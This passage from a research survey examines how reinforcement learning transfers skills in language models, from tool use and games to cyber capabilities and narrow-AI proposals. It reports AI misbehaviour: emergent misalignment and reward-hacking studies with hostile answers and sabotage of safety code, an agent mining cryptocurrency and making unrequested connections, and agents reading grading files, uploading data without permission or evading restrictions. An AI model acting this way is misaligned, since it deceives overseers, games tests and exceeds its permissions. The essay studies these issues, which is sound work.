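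To remove the shortcut, the researchers had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 for each unnecessary one. A right answer was worth 1, so one needless search halved the reward. With the choice of tool now directly rewarded, cue-driven searching on mathematics problems fell to almost nothing, and accuracy held up.

### How general the tool skills are

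The shortcut concerns when to use a tool, and a model can misjudge that but still operate the tool correctly. Skill in operating a tool seems to carry over more reliably. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained a model to use code on mathematics problems alone. The model also did better on questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy, and used the interpreter more on those questions.

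Their own method rewards correctly formatted tool calls as well as right answers, so their results for a ZeroTIR model are more relevant. That model averaged 48.9% on three sets of questions, mostly outside pure mathematics. An ordinary Qwen model averaged 44.7% without tools and 38.7% with them. Mathematics training had apparently made tools modestly helpful instead of distracting. Some of the gain may reflect better general reasoning, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on mathematics without tools.

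Stronger models can use a computer in flexible ways without any such training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models from 2025 a simple virtual computer and tasks unrelated to programming. In one chemistry task, a model that had only the names of some compounds downloaded, installed and ran software that converts such names into molecular structures. The prompt encouraged the models to explore but did not specify this tool. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did worse with the computer than without it, and its mathematics score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%.

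Cheng and colleagues then trained models on reading tasks, rewarding only the outcome. They put the reading material in files instead of the prompt, so a model had to explore to find what it needed. Before training, weaker models did worse with the computer than without it. After training, they did substantially better with it, including on kinds of task that were not in the training. The models also improved when they had no computer. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the models had practised breaking problems into parts and checking results with the computer, and now did the same in their written reasoning.

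## Whether training a language model on one task changes how it does others

Cheng and colleagues' models practised tasks with a computer and also improved at tasks without one, so training on one kind of task can change how a language model does others. To measure how far such effects reach, researchers train a model on a single subject, such as mathematics or a simple game, and test it on others.

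### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that did well at mathematics had improved little on other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains to other tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions.

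The published models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with each method on the same mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they used solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only correct answers.

| Average score | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
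|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. Most of the gain in that row comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. Neither method taught planning, so the original model was probably failing for some simpler reason, such as not answering in the expected format. Without that test, reinforcement learning still added 9.5 points, while fine-tuning added less than one.

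Fine-tuning lowered scores most on tasks that need little reasoning. On a test of following instructions, the fine-tuned model fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 70.0. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices less, and mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so". On mathematics, it also moved the network's activations less than half as far as fine-tuning did. On tasks that need little reasoning, the two methods moved them nearly the same distance, so this measure doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model scored so much lower on those tasks.

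We also can't tell from the experiment whether it mattered that the training task was mathematics. A model fresh from pretraining might improve at many tasks once it learns to reason at length and state a clear answer, whatever it is trained on.

### Training on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. Each model played against itself and received a reward only for the result. The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 games played by a stronger player.

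| Model | Before | Imitating expert games | Playing against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points in mathematics and science from three parlour games is surprising, and much more than hide-and-seek training did for building shelters. But the last two models in the table, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2.0 points or less. Much of what the other models learned from the games may therefore be what models ordinarily learn in later training.

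Results from a dice game that was not part of training support this suspicion. The untrained model won 0.2% of games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a version trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe is very unlikely to have taught it about dice, so it had probably learned to read the rules and reply with a legal move.

Practice at making legal moves can't fully explain the improvement, because the choice of opponent also mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random didn't improve the models, and training against a fixed model helped less than self-play, although both gave plenty of this practice. Liu and colleagues think opponents that keep improving force a model to reason, and they found similar reasoning in games and in mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated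 expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to play the arcade game Snake and to judge how far an object had turned. The model's average score on three sets of illustrated mathematics problems rose from 47.7 to 50.6. It gained more on geometry (44.8 to 57.1) and most on questions about pictures of simple objects (54.9 to 81.7), which seem closest to the games.

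In a check using only Snake, Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones. The average over these three groups of tests rose from 49.1 to only 49.4, whereas training on correct moves raised it to 62.3. The model still earned a small reward for correct formatting, so formatting alone doesn't explain the larger gain.

The mathematics gain is less impressive than it looks, however, because the Snake prompts included hints, such as to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without them, Snake training raised the mathematics score only from 47.7 to 48.0. Fine-tuning on the same game lowered it to 38.0, which fits what Huan and colleagues found.

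### One attempt or hundreds

These gains could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average over the two problems.

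| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solves more problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On a competition test, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

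A base model might get a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was sound. The base model was also likely to produce the trained model's solutions on the two problems where they checked this. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions that the base models could already produce. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, did let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

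*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later found much the same in a smaller case. It examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before this training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved how the model presented its answers, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

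### Replies from longer and more selective training

Some experiments find new abilities. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, by 10 to 30 points. Yue and colleagues tested models from the same project and found that the base models overtook the trained ones at large $k$. The number of attempts probably explains much of this disagreement.

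The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), in which NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. Progress eventually levelled off, but *BroRL* (2025) restarted it by sampling more solutions per problem, which suggests that the plateau came from too little exploration.

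*MATH-Beyond* (2025) measures such gains by taking problems that a base model fails to solve in large-scale sampling and counting how many a trained version can solve within 1,024 attempts. Most models trained with reinforcement learning solved few of them, though one solved 21%. Two distilled models solved 59% and 66%.

According to Chen, Zheng and colleagues' *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), pass@k can also hide new abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in the standard way and averaged its scores on two hard tests.

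| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 passes through the problems | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 training passes barely improved first-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@256 by nearly five points. Chen and colleagues followed individual problems and found that the model learned to solve some during training but lost the ability to solve a larger number.

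The example of problems A and B helps explain the losses. Training typically samples eight solutions per problem. In eight attempts, the base model solves B at least once only 15% of the time, so training usually has no correct solution to B to reinforce. The model solves A at least once 57% of the time, and each success makes it favour the approach that worked. But the base model was already almost certain to solve A at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on A can barely raise pass@256, and it may make the model less likely to try approaches that other problems need.

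When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. The model was never rewarded for a right answer to these problems, and training could only make the sampled wrong solutions less likely. It seems to have moved towards other solutions that it could already produce, though very rarely, which would be learning something new only in a weak sense.

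Pass@k can't sharply distinguish creating a skill from eliciting one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. An untrained agent in DoorKey also reaches the exit by luck if given enough attempts, but few people would say that training elicited its skill with keys. Two more useful questions are how rare success was before training and whether the model already had the parts of the skill.

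### Models with a known education

Nobody knows exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so some researchers pretrain small models on text they control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, taught models with 100 million parameters to solve word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, including some with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which makes these gains more convincing.

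They also tested whether the skill carried over to a different setting, such as problems about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when at most 0.1% of the pretraining data came from the second setting. When 1% did, it succeeded even on the longest problems, although the pretraining problems from that setting were all very simple.

Reinforcement learning can evidently extend a skill, but it needs a starting point. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined that starting point with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu first taught the models each operation separately and, in some versions, also gave them worked examples that combined the two. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

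| Combined examples before reinforcement learning | Success before, one attempt | Success before, 64 attempts | Success after, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |

In the first row, the model could do each operation perfectly but never happened to combine them, so it never earned a reward. A beginner in DoorKey has the same difficulty. A Gemma model with the same preparation also started at zero but reached 47.6%. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn from.

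*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems from two parts to five if the model had seen two-part examples, but did not help otherwise. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models separate functions and found that reinforcement learning alone taught them to combine the functions. Both findings could hold if, as Qu's results suggest, the outcome depends on whether a model hits on the combination by chance.

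How well a model combines skills in new ways depends on what it practises. In the number puzzle Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with, and puzzles that needed expressions with unfamiliar structures. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised mathematical skills one at a time improved greatly at each but did not reliably learn to combine them. Their accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

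### Checking and backtracking in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example of an apparently new skill comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in early 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model V3-Base, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to reconsider its own work, often with the word "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". Checking was not itself rewarded, so the model seems to check its work because doing so helps it reach correct answers, but this doesn't explain where the skill came from.

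*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested V3-Base itself on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already reflected on its work in this way. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. This is good evidence that training made an existing behavior more frequent.

How often a model checks its work before training may also affect how much it gains. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), a small Qwen model checked its work and backtracked far more often than a Llama model of the same size before either had practised Countdown. The same training then improved the Qwen model much more. The two models differ in many other ways that may explain the gap, but the study also gave models text with many examples of checking and backtracking, and Qu notes that these models then gained substantially more from reinforcement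 learning.

Some studies describe something closer to a new behaviour. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training and much more later. *Logic-RL* (2025) found a steady rise in words such as "check" and "verify" rather than a sudden jump, with some reflection by the tenth training step. A rise from a low level could mean that training created the behaviour or that it strengthened one the base model already had, so it matters how often the base model checks its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that a report of self-verification emerging in a model with about a trillion parameters did not include that rate.

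### A habit that spread without reward

Training can make an old skill more reliable, which serves the reward, but it can also spread behaviour that does not serve it. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, with a small bonus for being ahead of its starting position. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning their moves, a reward meant to encourage negotiation. It could keep a diary too, but earned nothing for writing in it.

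At that rate, fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for a supply centre, regardless of their content. Late in training, the model began sending duplicate messages, a simple way to collect more points, and also writing duplicate diary entries. Yan and colleagues found both patterns with an automatic tool that looks for recurring features in text, and confirmed them with a plain text search.

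They interpret this as a rewarded habit carrying over to a similar action. The same network writes both messages and diary entries, so a tendency to repeat one could easily affect the other. The training method could also explain it, because it gives every action in a game the same credit. If games with many duplicate messages also contained duplicate diary entries, training would have reinforced both. Unlike the credit for turning in circles in DoorKey, the credit for duplicate entries would not average out if those entries tended to accompany duplicate messages.

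The finding comes from one successful training run, and Yan and colleagues did not test either explanation by removing the message reward and retraining. Writing the same entry twice is hardly a skill, but training clearly made this unrewarded behaviour more common, with no apparent benefit to the return.

### When conduct changes more than skill

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a larger spillover, which they named *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of the time it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to that set.

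In a control experiment, models were trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the user in the examples asked for it to teach a class on computer security. These models stayed well behaved, so the insecure code alone did not cause the other models' misbehavior. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which deceived its user in the original set and did as the user asked in the control.

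Fine-tuning changed how GPT-4o tended to act on other tasks, but nothing suggests that it gave the model a new skill. GPT-4o could already write a villain's speech on request, and after fine-tuning it sometimes answered like a villain unasked. Pass@k would be the wrong test for this change, because it measures whether a model can succeed in at least one of k attempts rather than what it does by default.

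Later work supports this reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern in the model's activations that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good conduct, which would be surprising if the first training had built something elaborate. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code, and in models as small as half a billion parameters.

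Reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning on bad examples, can make a model misbehave outside the tasks it was trained on. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in unrelated situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time, although training had never rewarded this behavior. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

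## What developers have reported from large training runs

Most of the language-model experiments used fairly small models or trained them on a single subject. AI companies train much larger models on many kinds of task and observe how those models use real software. Their reports can cover skills too advanced for a small model, and behaviour that nobody set out to test. But a company rarely trains a second version of its largest model with one condition changed, so it has little to compare the first with. It also keeps most of its training data secret, and it may describe a striking incident without saying how rare such incidents are.

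All the systems in these reports learned from a broad collection of text before any reinforcement learning. At most, then, the reports can show whether training a pretrained model on some tasks makes it good at others that nobody trained it for. They can't show what a narrow reward would produce in an agent that starts from random weights.

### Security skills in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but released it only to selected partners because of its skill in computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests, which measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could misuse) and builds exploits (working ways of misusing them).

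In one test, Mythos Preview had to build exploits for vulnerabilities that Firefox's developers had already fixed in a later version of the browser. It produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded another 29 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause in each program from 1 to 5, where 5 meant taking complete control. Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten programs.

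The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
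| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The last two rows confirm that the improvement also appeared outside Anthropic's own tests. They don't show that the model could attack a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. If they are right, Mythos Preview shows transfer on a very large scale from ordinary programming to a specialised skill that the company had not set out to reward.

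Many of the vulnerabilities the model found in other tests were previously unknown, so it could not have remembered them from its training text. But the skill could still have come from practice, because a model that had trained on thousands of other programs could also find new flaws.

### Was the skill trained directly?

One rival conjecture, made without inside information, is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model on cyberattacks. Security would suit such training well because a program can check whether an attack has worked, there is plenty of software to practise on, and Anthropic already had systems for training models on programming tasks. The conjecture is also based on the model's scores, which improved far more in security than in most other areas. Large gains in one area often come from training aimed at it.

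Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, whereas the conjecture about this is based on published results. It depends partly on how large and how concentrated the jump was. The research organisation Epoch AI examined both in June 2026 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them measuring exploit building. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

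It is less clear how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities. Among 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

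So the clearest jump was in building exploits. That may look like a sign of direct training, but general improvement could have the same effect, because an exploit usually takes many steps and fails if any of them fails. Suppose it takes $n$ steps and the model succeeds at each with probability $s$, independently of the others. It then succeeds overall with probability

$$s^n$$

For an exploit with 20 steps, raising $s$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of completing it from about 1% to 36%. Real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent, so this is only an illustration. The network attack showed a similar pattern, though. Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and it finished the attack in three in ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never finished it. A sudden rise in finished exploits is therefore weak evidence that anyone trained the model to produce them.

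### Models kept away from security tasks

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it said that it had "intentionally avoided" training either model on security tasks, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Opus 5 was nevertheless better at security than Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. If Anthropic's description of the training mix is accurate, this is good evidence that general improvement can raise security skill.

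The untrained skill was also substantial. Epoch AI collected scores on a benchmark of complete attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never succeeded.

The comparison with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, is less favourable to Anthropic's explanation. Quartz (2026) reports that on the company's test with open-source projects, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 about 80%, but Opus 5 produced only 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as the best model on some tests of coding and office work, so weak programming does not explain the difference. If exploit building followed from skill at coding alone, one would expect the two models to be closer. The gap has persisted with the later Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic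 reports substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's security tests.

In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes part of the gap to the training that Anthropic left out. That is plausible, but the models may also differ in other important ways, such as size. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, design or training methods.

Anthropic may also have actively reduced Opus 5's security skills, in addition to leaving security tasks out of its training. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" these skills while training the earlier Opus 4.7. If it did something similar with Opus 5, the gap would overstate the effect of leaving the tasks out. Mythos 5 is also a later model than Mythos Preview, so evidence that Mythos 5 was trained on security tasks would not prove that Mythos Preview was.

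Anthropic's wording leaves some room for both explanations. "Did not explicitly train" is a weaker claim than "intentionally avoided training". It could be true of a model that had practised repairing security flaws as part of ordinary programming, and such a model would have learned much of what an exploit requires. Anthropic also writes that Opus 5's security skill "likely reflects" general gains, and uses similar wording for a smaller model, Sonnet 5. The word "likely" suggests that the company, too, is partly inferring where the skills came from.

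### What would settle the dispute

The published descriptions of training are too general to decide between the explanations. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, other datasets and text written by models, followed by "substantial post-training". Anthropic also says that the model's above-trend gains did not come from AI speeding up the company's research, which is compatible with either explanation. Anthropic's public summary of Opus 5's training data (2026) gives only a range for the amount of each type of data, such as text or images.

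The most useful disclosure would be a list of the tasks used in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning and what each one rewarded. If none rewarded finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, the conjecture that the model was directly trained to do so would be wrong. If some did, we would still need to know how much they contributed to its ability.

An ablation, which removes one part of training to measure its effect, could answer that. Anthropic could repeat the later training from the same pretrained model, replacing every security task with a programming task unrelated to security. It could then give the original and retrained models the Firefox test with the same number of attempts. If the retrained model also produced about 180 exploits, the security tasks would have made little difference, whereas if it produced only a handful, they would account for most of the skill. Training a third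 version without the tasks about repairing security flaws would show whether those tasks had served as indirect practice for writing exploits.

Repeating so much training would be expensive, but Anthropic already keeps versions of its models from different points in training. Testing these would show whether the ability to build exploits improved steadily along with programming or jumped when a particular set of tasks was added. Giving the earliest versions many attempts at building exploits would also help show how much later training had drawn out a skill the model already had from pretraining.

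### Unrequested behaviour in ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME to write software and carry out other tasks with tools. During training, the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found from the agent's logs that it had started the activity itself, making network connections that no task required and using some of the computing power meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

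The paper calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and states that the prompts did not request them and the tasks did not require them. The phrase is awkward, because a means to an end is not a side effect. But an act can be instrumental without being required, since it only has to raise the agent's chance of success. For example, a connection might give the agent access to a file or program that makes the task easier but isn't necessary.

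This could explain the connections, but it is a poor explanation for the mining. Cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests, and mining uses computing power the agent might need. The paper does not compare success rates with and without either act, so it provides no evidence that they were instrumental in this sense.

Mining resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom expected of capable agents with many different goals. But it would be an example only if the agent mined because the proceeds would help it achieve something later. The paper describes no such plan and no use of the proceeds.

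The agent may also have mined without having any further goal. If mining made no difference to success, the reward would not have discouraged it, as with the needless searches by Yang and colleagues' model, and the agent could have kept mining as often as its earlier training made likely. Training might also have reinforced mining by chance because it occurred in some successful episodes, as may have happened with the duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy. A behaviour that training steadily reinforces should become more common, but the violations followed no clear pattern over time. This is weak evidence against reinforcement, since the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or episodes.

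Before reinforcement learning, the team started with a pretrained Qwen3 model, trained it on about 500 billion more tokens of programming tasks and related material, and then had it imitate examples of agents at work. ROME could have learned how to make network connections and mine cryptocurrency at any of these stages. To find out what reinforcement learning added, the team could run the version from just before that stage on the same tasks and count how often it did the same things.

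### How often agents do what nobody asked

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents did things unrelated to their task, which accounts of single incidents don't show. They ran three language models as agents on 77 tasks, three times each. They recorded the programs each agent started, the files it opened and the internet addresses it contacted, rather than relying on the agent's own logs. Among the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests, they found unrelated activity in 16.

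| Model | Combinations examined | With unrelated activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 21 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 11 |

The agents used the network without being asked in 8 of the 16 cases, looked around the computer in 5 and read the files for grading their work in 6. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only the DeepSeek model read the grading files, so the overall figure of 18% is weak evidence about agents in general.

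It is also not the share of runs with unrelated activity, because a single run was enough to flag a combination. Between 16 and 48 of the 264 runs (6% to 18%) must have included some. Bühler and colleagues also defined "unrelated" broadly. They flagged one agent that was looking for fake entries in a bibliography because it searched the web with DuckDuckGo, which the task had not specified, though that seems a reasonable way to check a reference.

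Much of this activity could therefore be instrumental. Reading the grading files can help an agent pass, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise found that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation sought to learn how it scored them. Bühler and colleagues recount another case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without permission. It did this only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Unlike ROME's mining, the upload had an obvious connection to the task.

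Anthropic reports a much lower rate for a narrower set of acts. When it monitored the use of Opus 5 within the company, it found attempts to get round safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). These attempts, too, were aimed at finishing the user's task. An agent may produce many completions during one task. At 100 completions per task, a rate of one in 10,000 could affect up to one task in 100. The figure also counts only the attempts that the monitoring caught.

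Both sets of figures describe finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common. A pretrained model's training data includes text about web searches, test files and ways round restrictions, so the model might use some of these as soon as it has the tools.

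## What the evidence means for keeping AI systems narrow

Several proposals for safe AI would give each system a limited role instead of building one that can do everything. A limited role doesn't guarantee limited skills, since a pretrained language model starts any job with many abilities the job doesn't need. How much this matters depends on what each proposal limits.

### Services, tools and specialists

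In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests thinking of advanced AI systems as services that perform tasks rather than as minds that pursue goals. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Agents trained in episodes fit this definition, including the hide-and-seek players. A superintelligent translator would also fit it, even though translating well requires detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science.

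A bounded task can therefore require very broad knowledge. Drexler's approach depends on the system using that knowledge only for the task and stopping when the task is done, not on keeping the knowledge out of the system. Agents that do things nobody requested are a bigger problem for this approach than broad knowledge acquired from a narrow objective.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) recommends powerful and trustworthy tools instead. The essay's website describes the danger as a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A superhuman chess program is not general, and a translator that only answers requests is not autonomous, so neither has all three. Unplanned skills matter under this proposal because they could make a tool more general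 than its developers intended. If someone later let that tool act alone, it would have all three properties.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, favours systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and expects them to be easier to align and contain. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models rather than using a model that knows only medicine. Suleyman also plans an AI companion to help everyone learn, act and be productive, which is hard to call domain-specific.

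Microsoft has since moved further in this direction. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that the company's superintelligence team is building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. "Domain-specific" describes the job such a model does for a customer, but the model may be able to do much more.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so a company that removes the person can work faster and more cheaply. The other is that acting improves performance, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, what to compute and when to consult other software.

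Some of the experiments support the claim about performance, since Dasgupta and colleagues' agents and Jin and colleagues' model both benefited from making their own choices, the agents about interventions and the model about searches. But these agents acted within small domains, and a chess program that chooses all its own moves can still only play chess. Branwen's argument is therefore a stronger objection to withholding autonomy from a system than to limiting its range of skills.

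In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that even a tool that only searches for solutions might find one that works in a way its designers never considered. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and got a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Box surfing in hide-and-seek was a similar surprise. Bostrom also warned that a sufficiently powerful search might itself involve agent-like planning. The Sokoban network makes this more plausible because it learned to plan without a built-in planner, although its plans concerned only boxes on a grid.

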